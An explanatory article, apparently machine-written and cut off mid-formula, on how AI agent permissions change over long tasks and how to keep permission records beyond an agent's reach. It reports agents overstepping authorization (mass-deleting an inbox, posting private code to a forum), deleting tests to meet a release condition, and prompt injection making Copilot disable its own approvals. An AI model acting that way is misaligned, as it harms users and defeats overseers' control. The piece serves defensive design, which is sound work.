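# Permissions that change partway through long agent tasks

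## What an agent may do, and why that changes during a long task

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that read files, run commands, search the web, send messages or call online services. A person gives the agent a goal, and it works towards that goal, often for hours, without anyone directing each step. It seldom needs the same access at the end of such a task as it did at the start. A permission allows one operation on one resource, such as writing to a named code repository, and may have to be added or removed during the task. The design problem is to allow these changes without letting the agent decide its own permissions.

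### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works, and other agents work in much the same way. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

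The model also learns about its permissions from the prompt. Codex inserts a message that describes which folders the agent can write to, whether it has network access and when it should ask the user. If the user changes those settings partway through, Codex normally adds a new message and leaves the old one in place, because rewriting earlier text would discard cached computation. The prompt may then contain two descriptions of the model's permissions, one of them out of date. When the conversation becomes too long for the model to take in at once, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which can omit limits the user has set. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which this shortening kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. An instruction such as "don't publish anything yet", given in the first hour, may therefore be missing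 by the fifth.

### Where permissions enter

Text in the prompt influences what the model attempts, but the enforcement point, a component outside the model, allows or refuses each action. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the program enforces the permission rules and the model does not, so written instructions affect what the agent tries but not what it can do. Many projects seem to have missed this distinction. Shah and Kathrotia report that, in a study of the instruction files that projects keep for their agents, 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

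The coarsest way to restrict an agent is to remove tools from its tool list. In Claude Code, a rule that denies an entire tool removes it from the model's context, while a narrower rule leaves the tool there and blocks only the calls that match.

Credentials are the passwords, tokens and keys that online services accept as proof that a request comes from someone entitled to make it. They often grant more access than the task needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person. The system turns this permission into a general credential for sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and still lets the agent send the summary to anyone.

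Approval prompts stop the agent until a user or a designated reviewer explicitly approves. The approval may cover a single action or a wider grant, which is a recorded decision giving the agent one or more permissions under stated conditions. Sandboxes limit which files and network connections the agent's commands can reach, whatever those commands are. OpenAI describes Codex as combining the two, with a sandbox mode that sets what the agent can technically do and an approval policy that sets when it must ask first.

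None of these controls covers everything. One configuration in Anthropic's documentation lets the agent run project scripts and save changes locally, but blocks commands that begin with the instruction to push code to a server. The documentation warns that the rule does not match a push written in another form, and recommends sandboxing for file and network limits that should not depend on a command's wording. Codex's sandbox applies to Codex's own command tool, but tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside services to agents, have to enforce their own limits.

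A list of permissions can be a poor guide to an agent's authority, which is everything the agent can cause to happen at a given moment, directly or through the tools and credentials it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python" to run outside the sandbox. That permission is one line in a settings file, but it lets the agent do nearly anything it can write a program to do.

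### A failing build

Most of the difficulties show up in one ordinary case. A developer owns a software library whose build (the automated process that compiles and tests the code) has started failing. The developer asks an agent to find the cause and fix it, then moves on to other work.

| Point in the task | What happens | Permission at issue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent reads the source code and the build log | Read one repository | None |
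| Cause found | The agent edits the faulty files | Write to that repository | Widening |
| Build passes | The agent prepares a corrected release for other projects to download | Publish to the public package registry | Widening, with the owner's approval |
| Release pending | The owner hears of a second fault and withdraws the approval | Publish | Narrowing |

A widening lets the agent do something it was not allowed to do before, while a narrowing only removes permissions. Unlike the earlier steps, publishing has an effect, which is a lasting change outside the agent's workspace. Other projects may download the release within minutes, and the owner cannot recall those copies. Withdrawing permission also may not stop a release that is already in progress. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted.

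### Three sources of change

Sometimes the owner changes the agent's permissions, as with the withdrawn approval, or when a developer sees halfway through that the agent will need a second repository and adds it without being asked. How soon the change takes effect depends on the harness. A Claude Code user can now edit the rules while the agent is working, and the change applies from the next tool call. Before version 2.1.234, the user's command didn't run until the whole turn had finished, which could be too late for an owner trying to stop a release.

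Under the policy OpenAI calls "on-request", Codex works inside its sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot from use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. A separate reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Only a small share of actions needed review, but 720 requests are still a lot for one person to read carefully.

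The remaining source of change is a rule that takes effect without anyone asking at that moment. The rule may react to the agent's state. Codex stops a run after repeated denials, partly to discourage attempts to game the reviewer, and a lease, which is a grant that ends by itself at a set time, works on the same principle. A rule may also react to what the agent has read. Such rules guard against prompt injection, which is the use of instructions hidden in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. This is possible because the agent loop puts a web page or a build log into the same prompt as the owner's request, and the model may treat a sentence in the page or log as an order. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark on which an agent built on a frontier model followed injected instructions in about a quarter of the cases. To limit this risk, a rule might suspend the build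 agent's permission to publish once it has opened a public forum thread, until a person has looked at the release.

An agent should never treat what it reads as permission in itself. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that informs a decision from the authority to make one. An agent can use a trusted directory to find the address of the recipient its user named. But if a retrieved document contains a request to send a copy to someone else, that would be a new disclosure, and only a person or procedure with the power to widen the grant can approve it. In the build case, even if a forum answer correctly identifies the broken component, it doesn't authorize the agent to publish.

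One case fits none of the three. Bolin notes that an MCP server can change the list of tools it offers mid-conversation. If the owner's grant covers whatever that server provides, a new tool widens the agent's permissions without anyone deciding to. The safer design treats the new tool as a request for permission and waits for an answer.

### Why a set fixed at the start fits badly

Choosing the permissions once and leaving them fixed is simpler, and it means there is no process for widening them that someone could trick. Trębacz and colleagues, for example, found in their own testing that their reviewing agent could be misled into approving commands. A fixed set is probably the right choice for a task whose steps the owner knows in advance.

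An agent works out most of its plan as it goes. In Zhou and Zhang's formulation, *G* is the set of permissions in the current grant, and *A*(π) is the set that a plan π requires. The agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies *A*(π) ⊆ *G*, meaning that the grant already includes every permission the plan needs. If the plan is known in advance, the owner can set *G* equal to *A*(π). But the agent has to read the logs to find out whether the failing build comes from the library's own code, a new version of a component it depends on, or the configuration of the build server. A grant that covers all three would let the agent reconfigure the server while it corrects a typing error, but one that covers only the most likely cause would leave it unable to fix the others. Even if the owner guesses the right permissions, the agent would hold permission to publish all afternoon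 when it needs it for only a few minutes.

Users end up widening permissions that are too narrow. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who, when an agent keeps stopping, switch to a mode with no enforced limits, write sweeping rules like the "python" one, or approve requests they have not understood.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on the opposite error in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and ran each with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something its user had not authorized. One task closely resembles the failing build. The user asked for a diagnosis of a compilation error and let the agent consult a forum. The agent posted sensitive code there under the user's account, then reported the correct fix,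 so it would have passed a test that checked only whether it solved the problem.

The 19.2% figure measures what can happen when only the user's words limit the agent. It is not a rate for everyday use, because the tasks were derived from known failures and the test environment deliberately left the forbidden action open. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). On matched tasks, the agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%). *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "authorization drift" for violations that arise from an agent's pursuit of its own goal, without an attacker. A defence built only against prompt injection would miss these violations.

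Relying on the agent to ask when it is unsure may help, but agents often fail to ask. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of cases, compared with 21.6% for the rest, though the comparison does not establish that asking was the cause. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, counted 276 instances of an agent taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without seeking permission, and 81 of an agent asking when it had no need to. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, concludes that the surrounding system should decide again what the agent may do whenever the work turns into a materially different task. Under that rule, moving from repairing the build to publishing the library would require a new decision.

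Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permissions in stages, first authorizing limited exploration, then letting the agent look for an adequate plan within the permissions it already has, and asking the user separately for any wider ones. Permissions also need to end. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse.

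### Least privilege and complete mediation

Computer security researchers faced these problems long before language models existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles, two of which are directly relevant to agents.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. In a long agent task, "job" could mean the whole task or the current step. The build agent needs permission to publish from the start if the job is the whole repair, but only at the publishing step if the job is the current step. The permissions needed also depend on the plan. Suppose the agent could find the fault by running tests locally or by sending the source code to an outside analysis service. Only the second plan requires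 permission to disclose the code, so the task can be done without it. Trimming permissions after the agent has settled on a plan is therefore too late, because that plan may require permissions the task does not.

Complete mediation means that every access to every object must pass a check, including during start-up, recovery and shutdown. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by storing the result of an earlier check, because the stored result must be updated when the permission changes. Agents make the principle harder to satisfy because one command may start a script that calls an outside service, or hand part of the task to another agent (a sub-agent). A check on the original command does not cover what the script or sub-agent does.

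The same paper treats changing permissions as a severe complication because they make it harder to determine whether a user could ever open a file. One must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the list of people with access, whether he can change who may edit that list, and so on. Similarly, a build agent without permission to publish could gain it if it can edit the file that lists its permissions.

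Any scheme for changing permissions during a task therefore has to specify who may change the record, whether permissions can grow as well as shrink, and how to make sure a change is in effect when the action happens. If the agent can tamper with the record, the record can't limit what the agent does. Permissions that can only shrink are easier to reason about, but the build agent must then either hold permission to publish from the beginning or never publish at all. In a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, the system checks the approval, the owner withdraws it, and the release still goes out because the system relies on the earlier check.

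## Keeping the record of permissions out of the agent's reach

The build agent must be unable to edit any input that the enforcement point checks before allowing an action. Besides the file that lists the agent's permissions, these inputs can include a rules file, a saved approval, a note in the agent's memory or a status like "tests passed". Whoever can write to one of them can change the decision and end up with more permission than anyone meant to give, which security engineers call privilege escalation. This can happen even if the checking code has no bugs, because the code may be working from a false input.

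An agent may change the record of its permissions without its user's involvement. If the agent follows injected instructions, whoever wrote them can use its write access. Even without an attacker, an agent may change a setting because it blocks the task.

A status is the easiest input to overlook. Suppose the owner of the library allows the agent to publish once the tests pass. The agent has permission to edit the repository, which contains the tests, so it can delete any failing test and satisfy the condition without touching the list of permissions. The owner can prevent this by keeping a copy of the tests that the agent can't edit and running them on a server where the agent can't write the results.

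### Rules kept in the conversation

The model's context is the least reliable place to record a permission. Besides the user's messages, it contains the agent's own output and text from every web page, email or log the agent reads, and the harness rewrites it when it grows too long.

A case from February 2026 shows how a rule kept there can fail. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to their email, calendars and other accounts. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried it on a small test inbox, then moved it to her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it began deleting her mail. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

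Yue's explanation appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the shortening of the context, and "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction." This is probably right, but she also wondered whether she had missed an instruction to "be proactive" when she earlier deleted all the ones she could find in the agent's files. Under either explanation, only text protected several hundred emails from the agent.

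Afterwards the agent saved the rule to a memory file, which survives compaction, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains. This keeps the rule from being lost, but the agent can edit the file, and the model still might not follow the rule. Yue would have been safer with a mail credential that let the agent read messages but not delete them, or a harness that held every deletion until she confirmed it.

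Ding and colleagues point out that a false memory entry, planted during one ordinary interaction, can influence an agent long after the attacker has gone. They also cite a benchmark that tests whether a change to one memory reaches the entries that depend on it. Memory systems scored only 3% on one type of task and 1% on another. So after an owner withdraws an approval, the agent's memory may still hold a note, derived from that approval, that the owner is happy for releases to go out. If the note is no longer linked to its source, the agent has nothing to check it against. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim in a summary to the original evidence, so that an approval to send a report to one recipient keeps that limit when the agent summarizes it.

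### Rules kept in files

A record of permissions kept in a workspace file doesn't fade as a conversation does, but the agent can change it, because it needs write access to the workspace to do its job. Other contributors to the repository and any script the build runs can change it too.

In August 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw involving GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. Injected instructions could lead Copilot to edit its own settings file and switch off user approval for later operations, according to *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025), which summarises a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official record of the flaw (CVE-2025-53773), links to Rehberger's report. It rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10 and classes it as command injection that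 lets an attacker run code on the user's machine. Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 17.14.12 of its Visual Studio 2022 programming environment.

The following month, Microsoft added a broader protection to its code editor, Visual Studio Code. According to Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent now asks the user before it edits certain sensitive files. By default, these include files in common system folders, files outside the workspace, and "dotfiles", whose names begin with a dot and which often hold configuration.

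An operating system rule that denies write access to the settings file protects it better than asking the user before an edit, because the rule applies to every program the agent starts, however that program spells the path. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that asking doesn't guarantee against changes made by commands and other tools, and that modes which approve actions automatically can bypass it. In November 2025 Microsoft published two advisories about ways around the same protection. Microsoft attributes one to path traversal, in which a file path leads outside the permitted folder. The other describes an attacker who places a malicious file in a repository and waits for the user to ask Copilot to review it.

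A file the agent never edits can still widen the agent's permissions if someone else can edit it. For example, a project may include a configuration file that lists MCP servers to start. Once the user has marked the project as trusted, Visual Studio Code can start those servers without asking again, so its guidance is to review the file first, including any changes other people have made.

Moving the settings out of the workspace helps only if the agent cannot write outside the workspace. Coding agents often run under the user's own account, which can write to most of the user's files. By September 2025 some agents had blocked changes to their own settings but not to each other's, and Rehberger found that two agents on one machine could undo this protection. As Willison describes it, an attacker could trick one agent into loosening another's configuration, and the second agent could then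 loosen the first's. In the passage Willison quotes, Rehberger judged that the tools of the time generally did not handle the problem well, and called for better isolation and stronger defaults.

Isolation here means running each agent in a container, a walled-off environment with its own files, and keeping every agent's settings outside all the containers. Visual Studio Code's confirmation for dotfiles and outside files provides some of the same protection, with the limits already described. Giving each agent a separate working copy of the code isn't enough because, according to Visual Studio Code, this separates the working files but not the agents' access to the machine.

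Some organisations put an administrator in control of the record. GitHub (2026) lets them deliver Copilot's settings through the software that manages company computers, or through a settings file on computers which that software doesn't manage. The file gives the same protection only if the agent's account can't write to it. An administrator's record also restricts only the programs that check it. Claude and Codex can't enforce Copilot's managed controls, so Visual Studio Code disables both agents where those controls apply, unless an administrator makes an exception.

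The person entitled to write the record can also get it wrong. Visual Studio Code's developers found that users weren't thinking hard about the consequences before turning on a setting that approves every tool call. Some wrongly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands automatically. The developers added a warning and renamed the setting without carrying over earlier choices, so every user who wanted it had to turn it on again.

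### A separate service, and what it should believe

The strongest arrangement puts the record in a service that the agent can send requests to but can't modify. The service can also hold the credentials. In SUDP, a design described by Zhou and Zhang, the user approves a standardised description of an operation. A custodian outside the agent keeps the credentials, checks the user's approval and carries out the approved operation itself, so the agent never holds a password that it could use for something else.

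Such a service can still fail if it trusts what the agent tells it. Web developers avoid the equivalent mistake by following the rule that a server must not trust authorization data held by the client, because a visitor can change anything their browser stores or sends. If a shop's website stores "role: customer" in the browser and accepts whatever the browser sends back, a visitor can change the entry to "role: administrator". The server should keep the role in its own database and use the browser's session identifier only to look it up. A digital signature on the stored role would expose tampering, but it would remain valid after the shop had withdrawn the role, so the server would still need to check its own record.

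Like a browser, an agent can put anything in the requests it sends. When the build agent sends a request to publish with a field marked "approved by owner", the model wrote that field, perhaps after reading a forum post that mentioned an approval. The service should ignore the field and look for an approval that arrived through the owner's own login.

### The confused deputy

A service that keeps a perfect record of permissions can still do damage with its own permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the problem with a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) kept usage statistics in the system folder where it was stored, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one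 user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing information.

Every component had followed its rules. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the operators who gave it its own permission. The compiler was supposed to use the operators' permission for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using.

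The obvious fixes worked badly. The compiler couldn't refuse all names in the system folder, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there, and banning only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The engineers let programs choose between their two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

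Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. The operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability to supply, and typing the file's name would not make the compiler write to it.

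Agents' tools can become confused deputies in the same way. Suppose the build agent can't write to its permission file, but it can call a backup tool that runs under an administrator's account and restores any file the caller names. If the agent names last week's permission file, which is looser, the tool restores it over the current one. The tool should use the agent's permissions when the agent calls it, or accept only a reference to a folder the agent may already write to.

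Capabilities solve less of the problem for agents than they did at Tymshare. They stop an agent from borrowing a tool's permissions, but if the agent holds capabilities for two mailboxes, injected text can still cause it to use the wrong one. Hardy also thought that capabilities had to be the foundation of a system, because some systems that added them to older mechanisms had the drawbacks of both. Most agents run on operating systems built around those older mechanisms.

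### Evidence and the right to widen a grant

An agent has to act on what it reads, so the design can't treat all outside text as irrelevant. Zhou and Zhang propose asking which decisions each source may influence. In their example, the grant allows the agent to send a summary to a partner's contact. The directory may identify that contact as Alice, but the retrieved document can't add Bob as a recipient, even if everything else in it is accurate.

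Restricting the form of an answer isn't enough to make it safe to act on. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". This leaves almost no room for injected instructions, but a "yes" can still send confidential data outside the organisation, so the system has to check that the source is entitled to approve releases.

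A user can grant that entitlement in advance, for example by telling the agent to follow a manager's task list as long as every task falls within a stated set of actions. The agent can then take on new tasks from the list without gaining new permissions. For changes that go beyond the stated set of actions, Zhou and Zhang point to Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy and requires approval before the policy expands.

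The distinction between choosing and widening is less clear than the example suggests. If the grant covers "the partner's contact", then anyone who can edit the directory can change who receives the summary without changing the wording of the grant. A designer can put Alice's address in the grant, limit recipients to the partner's domain, or protect the directory as carefully as the permission rules. The first option is the safest, but it will fail when Alice changes jobs.

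### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer can start with one consequential action and list every input to the decision to allow it, along with everyone who can write to each input. The list for the build agent's permission to publish might look like this.

| Input | How the agent could change it | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that allows publishing | Edit a settings file in the repository | Keep the rule where only the owner's account can write |
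| "Tests passed" | Edit or delete the tests | Run protected tests on a separate server |
| Owner's approval | Report that the owner agreed | Accept approval only through the owner's login |
| Description of the release shown to the owner | Write a misleading description | Generate it from the actual files and destination |
| Address of the registry | Edit the project's configuration | Fix the address in the grant |

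The description belongs on the list because it shapes the owner's decision. If it is poor, the owner may approve a different action from the one they had in mind. Visual Studio Code advises users to review the actual commands, paths, addresses and accounts, not only the agent's explanation.

A reviewer can work out what the agent could change, directly or indirectly, by starting with a list of what it can write itself. The reviewer then adds anything that a tool, script or other agent would change at the agent's request, or after reading something already on the list, and repeats this step until nothing new appears. The permission file goes on the list because the backup tool can change it, and a second coding agent on the same machine may be able to as well. If the finished list includes a rule, approval or status that the decision relies on, the agent may be able to widen its own permissions.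 The method can raise false alarms, since a tool may refuse bad requests, but in those cases the reviewer learns which refusal the permission system depends on.

The list should also cover start-up and failure. A harness that reads its settings only at start-up may look safe until it restarts and loads whatever the agent has written since. If the record is missing or unreadable, the enforcement point should refuse the action. Otherwise the agent could get around its limits by deleting the record instead of rewriting it.

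The agent has to supply some inputs, such as the request itself. It may describe the action it is requesting, as long as nothing it writes can expand what the grant allows. Letting the agent give up permissions is much less dangerous than letting it add them. Injected text could then make the agent drop a permission it needs and stall the task, but the agent could not gain a new permission this way.

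## Choosing between permissions that only shrink and permissions that can be granted and withdrawn

If giving up permissions is much less dangerous than gaining them, a designer could forbid the agent from gaining any during the task. In this monotonic scheme, the owner chooses the agent's permissions at the start, and after that the set can only shrink. In a revocable scheme, the owner can also grant permissions while the task runs and later withdraw them.

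Let *A*(*t*) be the set of actions that the enforcement point would allow at time *t*, where *t* goes up by one at each event in the task. A scheme is monotonic if, for every *t*,

*A*(*t*+1) ⊆ *A*(*t*).

Applying this repeatedly gives *A*(*t*) ⊆ *A*(0), so the enforcement point never allows anything that it would have refused at the start. In a revocable scheme,

*A*(*t*+1) = (*A*(*t*) \ *N*(*t*)) ∪ *W*(*t*),

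where *N*(*t*) contains the actions that a narrowing removes and *W*(*t*) those that a widening adds. A reviewer of a monotonic scheme only has to examine *A*(0). For a revocable scheme, the reviewer also has to work out what could ever appear in *W*(*t*), which depends on who decides and what could mislead them.

The definition covers the actions allowed, not the wording of the rules, so *A*(*t*) can grow while the rules stay the same. Under the rule "publish once the tests pass", for example, it grows when the tests pass. When analysing such a rule, it is safest to count publishing as allowed from the start. *A*(*t*) also leaves out authority, which can grow without any change in permissions, for instance when another contributor adds a line to a script that the agent may run.

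### The failing build under each scheme

Suppose the build agent starts with permission to read and write the library's repository. If its permissions can only shrink, the owner must also decide at the start whether to let it publish.

| Event | Only shrinks, publishing included | Only shrinks, publishing left out | Revocable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text in a forum post leads the agent to publish a tampered release | Allowed | Refused | Refused unless the owner approves |
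| The fix is ready and the owner wants it released | Allowed | Refused | Allowed once the owner approves |
| The owner hears of a second fault and withdraws permission | Publishing stops | Nothing to withdraw | Publishing stops |
| The agent corrects the second fault and the owner wants it released | Refused | Refused | Allowed once the owner approves again |

The last row shows a drawback of monotonic schemes. Because withdrawal is final, an owner who is only moderately worried about a release has a reason to leave the permission in place.

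The owner can get around a refusal by starting a new session with broader permissions. This needs the same care as widening permissions mid-session. If the new session starts from the old session's notes, any injected text in them carries over, and the agent reading it can now publish.

### Two opposite meanings of "monotonic"

In access-control theory, Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* defines a monotonic system as one in which nobody can delete rights or destroy the users, programs and files that the rights concern, so *A*(*t*) ⊆ *A*(*t*+1) in the notation above. In work on confining programs, "monotonic" usually means that a program never regains rights it has given up, which is the meaning used here.

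Both uses of "monotonic" are reasonable, since in each case a set changes in only one direction. But a theorem about one kind of system may be false for the other. The 1978 paper *Monotonic Protection Systems*, by Michael Harrison and Walter Ruzzo, is about rights that accumulate, so it doesn't support a scheme in which they shrink.

### Deciding whether a right can leak

Theorists study systems in which rights can spread to find out whether a right that an owner grants today could later reach someone the owner never meant to have it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, called this the safety problem and defined it precisely.

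Their model is a table, called the access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present, then carries out operations such as entering a right, deleting one, or creating a new subject. For example, one command checks that Sam owns a file and then enters "read" in Joe's cell for that file. A command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that did not contain it. The starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it.

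Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every protection system whether a right can leak. Their proof constructs a system that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Subjects represent the cells of the machine's tape, and rights record the symbols on the tape and the machine's current state. One right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen.

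Restricted systems are often easier to analyse. *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992) reviews results for several of them, including those from the 1978 paper. *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* (Li and Tripunitara) adds an algorithm for the Graham-Denning scheme, an early design in which owners decide who may use their files.

| System | Can an algorithm decide whether a right can leak? | Source |
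|---|---|---|
| Any set of commands | No | Harrison and colleagues |
| Each command performs a single operation | Yes, but no known algorithm is fast for every set of commands | Harrison and colleagues |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but no known algorithm is fast in every case | Harrison and colleagues |
| No deletion, and each command tests one right | Yes | Sandhu |
| No deletion, and each command tests two rights | No | Sandhu |
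| Take-grant, a deliberately simple model | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size | Sandhu |
| Graham-Denning | Yes, in time proportional to the cube of the input's size | Li and Tripunitara |

Tripunitara and Li found and repaired an error in the 1976 proof for single-operation commands, and the result still holds. The error was the assumption that deletions could never matter. A deletion can make a leak possible, because deleting a right and entering it again in the same cell counts as a leak under the 1976 definition.

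It may still be possible to analyse a revocable scheme for agents. The theorem by Harrison and colleagues rules out a single checker that gives the right answer for every set of rules for changing permissions. They pointed out that a particular system might still be proved safe. Li and Tripunitara call it a myth that safety is undecidable whenever owners control access to their own files.

Two ingredients of the hard cases are commands that create new subjects without limit and commands that test several rights together. An agent platform has both if agents can create sub-agents and pass permissions to them under rules with several conditions. Limiting the number of sub-agents makes the question decidable in principle, but the answer may still take too long to compute. A small, fixed set of rules is better than a flexible policy language that nobody can analyse.

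For a single agent whose permissions can only shrink, the problem disappears, because no command ever adds a right to the table. Creating a sub-agent brings part of the problem back, because it adds a row to the table and puts rights in it, which counts as a leak. The system can keep this harmless by giving a sub-agent only permissions that its parent already has.

Sandhu points out that a worst-case analysis can ignore a deletion if someone can undo it by granting the right again. In a revocable scheme, this means that if the owner withdraws the build agent's permission to publish but a reviewing agent could restore it, the analysis should treat the build agent as able to publish. Otherwise its result holds only if the reviewing agent never makes a mistake.

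The analysis also has to account for people the owner trusts. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting their rows and columns before testing for leaks. Li and Tripunitara showed that this can miss a leak that passes through a trusted party who initiates nothing. They keep trusted parties in the model and rule out only the changes those parties would initiate. The question is then whether the build agent could gain permission to publish if the owner did nothing, with the owner's account and the administrator's backup tool still in place.

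### Systems that only narrow

Several widely used systems enforce one-way narrowing, each within a boundary that a designer needs to know.

In OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, a program can call the function pledge with a list of the kinds of operation it still needs, such as reading files or using the network. Later calls can shorten the list but not lengthen it. If the program attempts anything else, the system normally kills it. A typical program opens its configuration files first and calls pledge before it handles untrusted input. If it has kept permission to start other programs, those programs run without any pledge unless the original also set limits for them.

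A companion function, unveil, restricts the files a program can access. The first call hides everything except the path it names, and later calls can reveal more paths until the program locks the list. The scheme is monotonic only after the lock. An agent harness could work the same way, with trusted start-up code assembling the permissions and locking them before the model reads anything.

Linux has a flag called no_new_privs, which a process can set but never clear, and which every process it starts inherits. Normally, a process can gain privileges by starting certain programs, as when a user runs a command as the administrator. Once the flag is set, starting a program can't add privileges this way. The flag doesn't remove privileges the process already has or stop another process from handing it an open file. It also doesn't affect a separate service that already runs as the administrator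 and accepts requests, such as a backup tool.

Macaroons apply one-way narrowing to credentials. A service issues a macaroon with an identifier and a tag, which it computes with a secret key *k*. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a condition, called a caveat, such as "read only" or "expires at 5 pm". The tags form a chain:

σ₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier), σᵢ = HMAC(σᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ).

HMAC turns a key and a message into a short tag, and nobody has a practical way to recover the key from the tag. To add a caveat, the holder computes a new tag, using the current tag as the key and the caveat as the message, then passes on only the new tag. Removing the caveat would require the earlier tag, which the recipient doesn't have. The service knows the original key *k*, so it can recompute the chain and check every caveat.

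The build agent could give a sub-agent a macaroon that allows reading one repository until 5 pm, without contacting the service first. The sub-agent could restrict the macaroon further but not extend it. But the build agent still holds the broader original, and injected text could lead it to hand over the original instead.

### Limits taken from the user's request

Mechanisms like macaroons can enforce a limit once someone has stated it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, address the step before that, which is working out the limit from what the user asked. A gateway outside the model reads the user's own message, ignoring attachments and web pages, and issues a short-lived certificate that states which kinds of action the request justifies and on which resources. The resulting session policy must satisfy

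*P*<sub>session</sub>(*u*) ⪯ *P*<sub>static</sub>(*a*),

where *u* is the request, *a* is the application through which the agent connects, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The static policy is what the organisation allows that application to do in general.

Suppose the static policy allows both reading and exporting records, and the user asks for a summary of this period's records. The certificate covers reading and summarizing, so the gateway hides the export tool and refuses any calls to it. The gateway also checks the contents of each call, so if the user asked to delete record 123, a call to delete record 124 fails.

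This condition compares *A*(*t*) with a fixed ceiling set by the static policy, not with its value earlier in the session, so *A*(*t*) can still grow up to that ceiling. For example, when a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks, the gateway first issues a certificate for reading. It issues another for deletion, which the static policy also allows, only after the user has chosen a record and confirmed.

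Even if the gateway misreads the request, the agent can't exceed the ceiling, because every call must also pass the static policy. Keeping the agent to what the user asked is harder, because the certificate has to be right. In Zhu and Wang's tests with three open-weight models, the models correctly identified the general kind of action in 73–85% of cases but the exact resource limits in only 18–58%.

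They then ran the whole system on 306 trials. Of the 198 that involved an attack or an ambiguous request, 40 produced an unsafe draft that the system accepted for review, and none led to a completed unsafe action. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the system also completed none of the 108 harmless trials without review. In 36 of those it produced a draft for a person to approve, and in 67 the model made a malformed call. They also replayed the recorded trials with stricter checks on the certificates. The share of trials with unsafe drafts fell from 20% to zero, but the share of harmless requests that reached at least a draft also fell, from 33% to 14%.

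Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, comes closer to a monotonic scheme. Whoever starts the session declares its purpose in advance, including the permitted resources and types of action and any resources that are off limits. The system signs this declaration, and the model can't change it. Muruaga calls the check against it intent binding. If *S* is the agent's wider scope and Ψ the declared intent, then for every action *a*,

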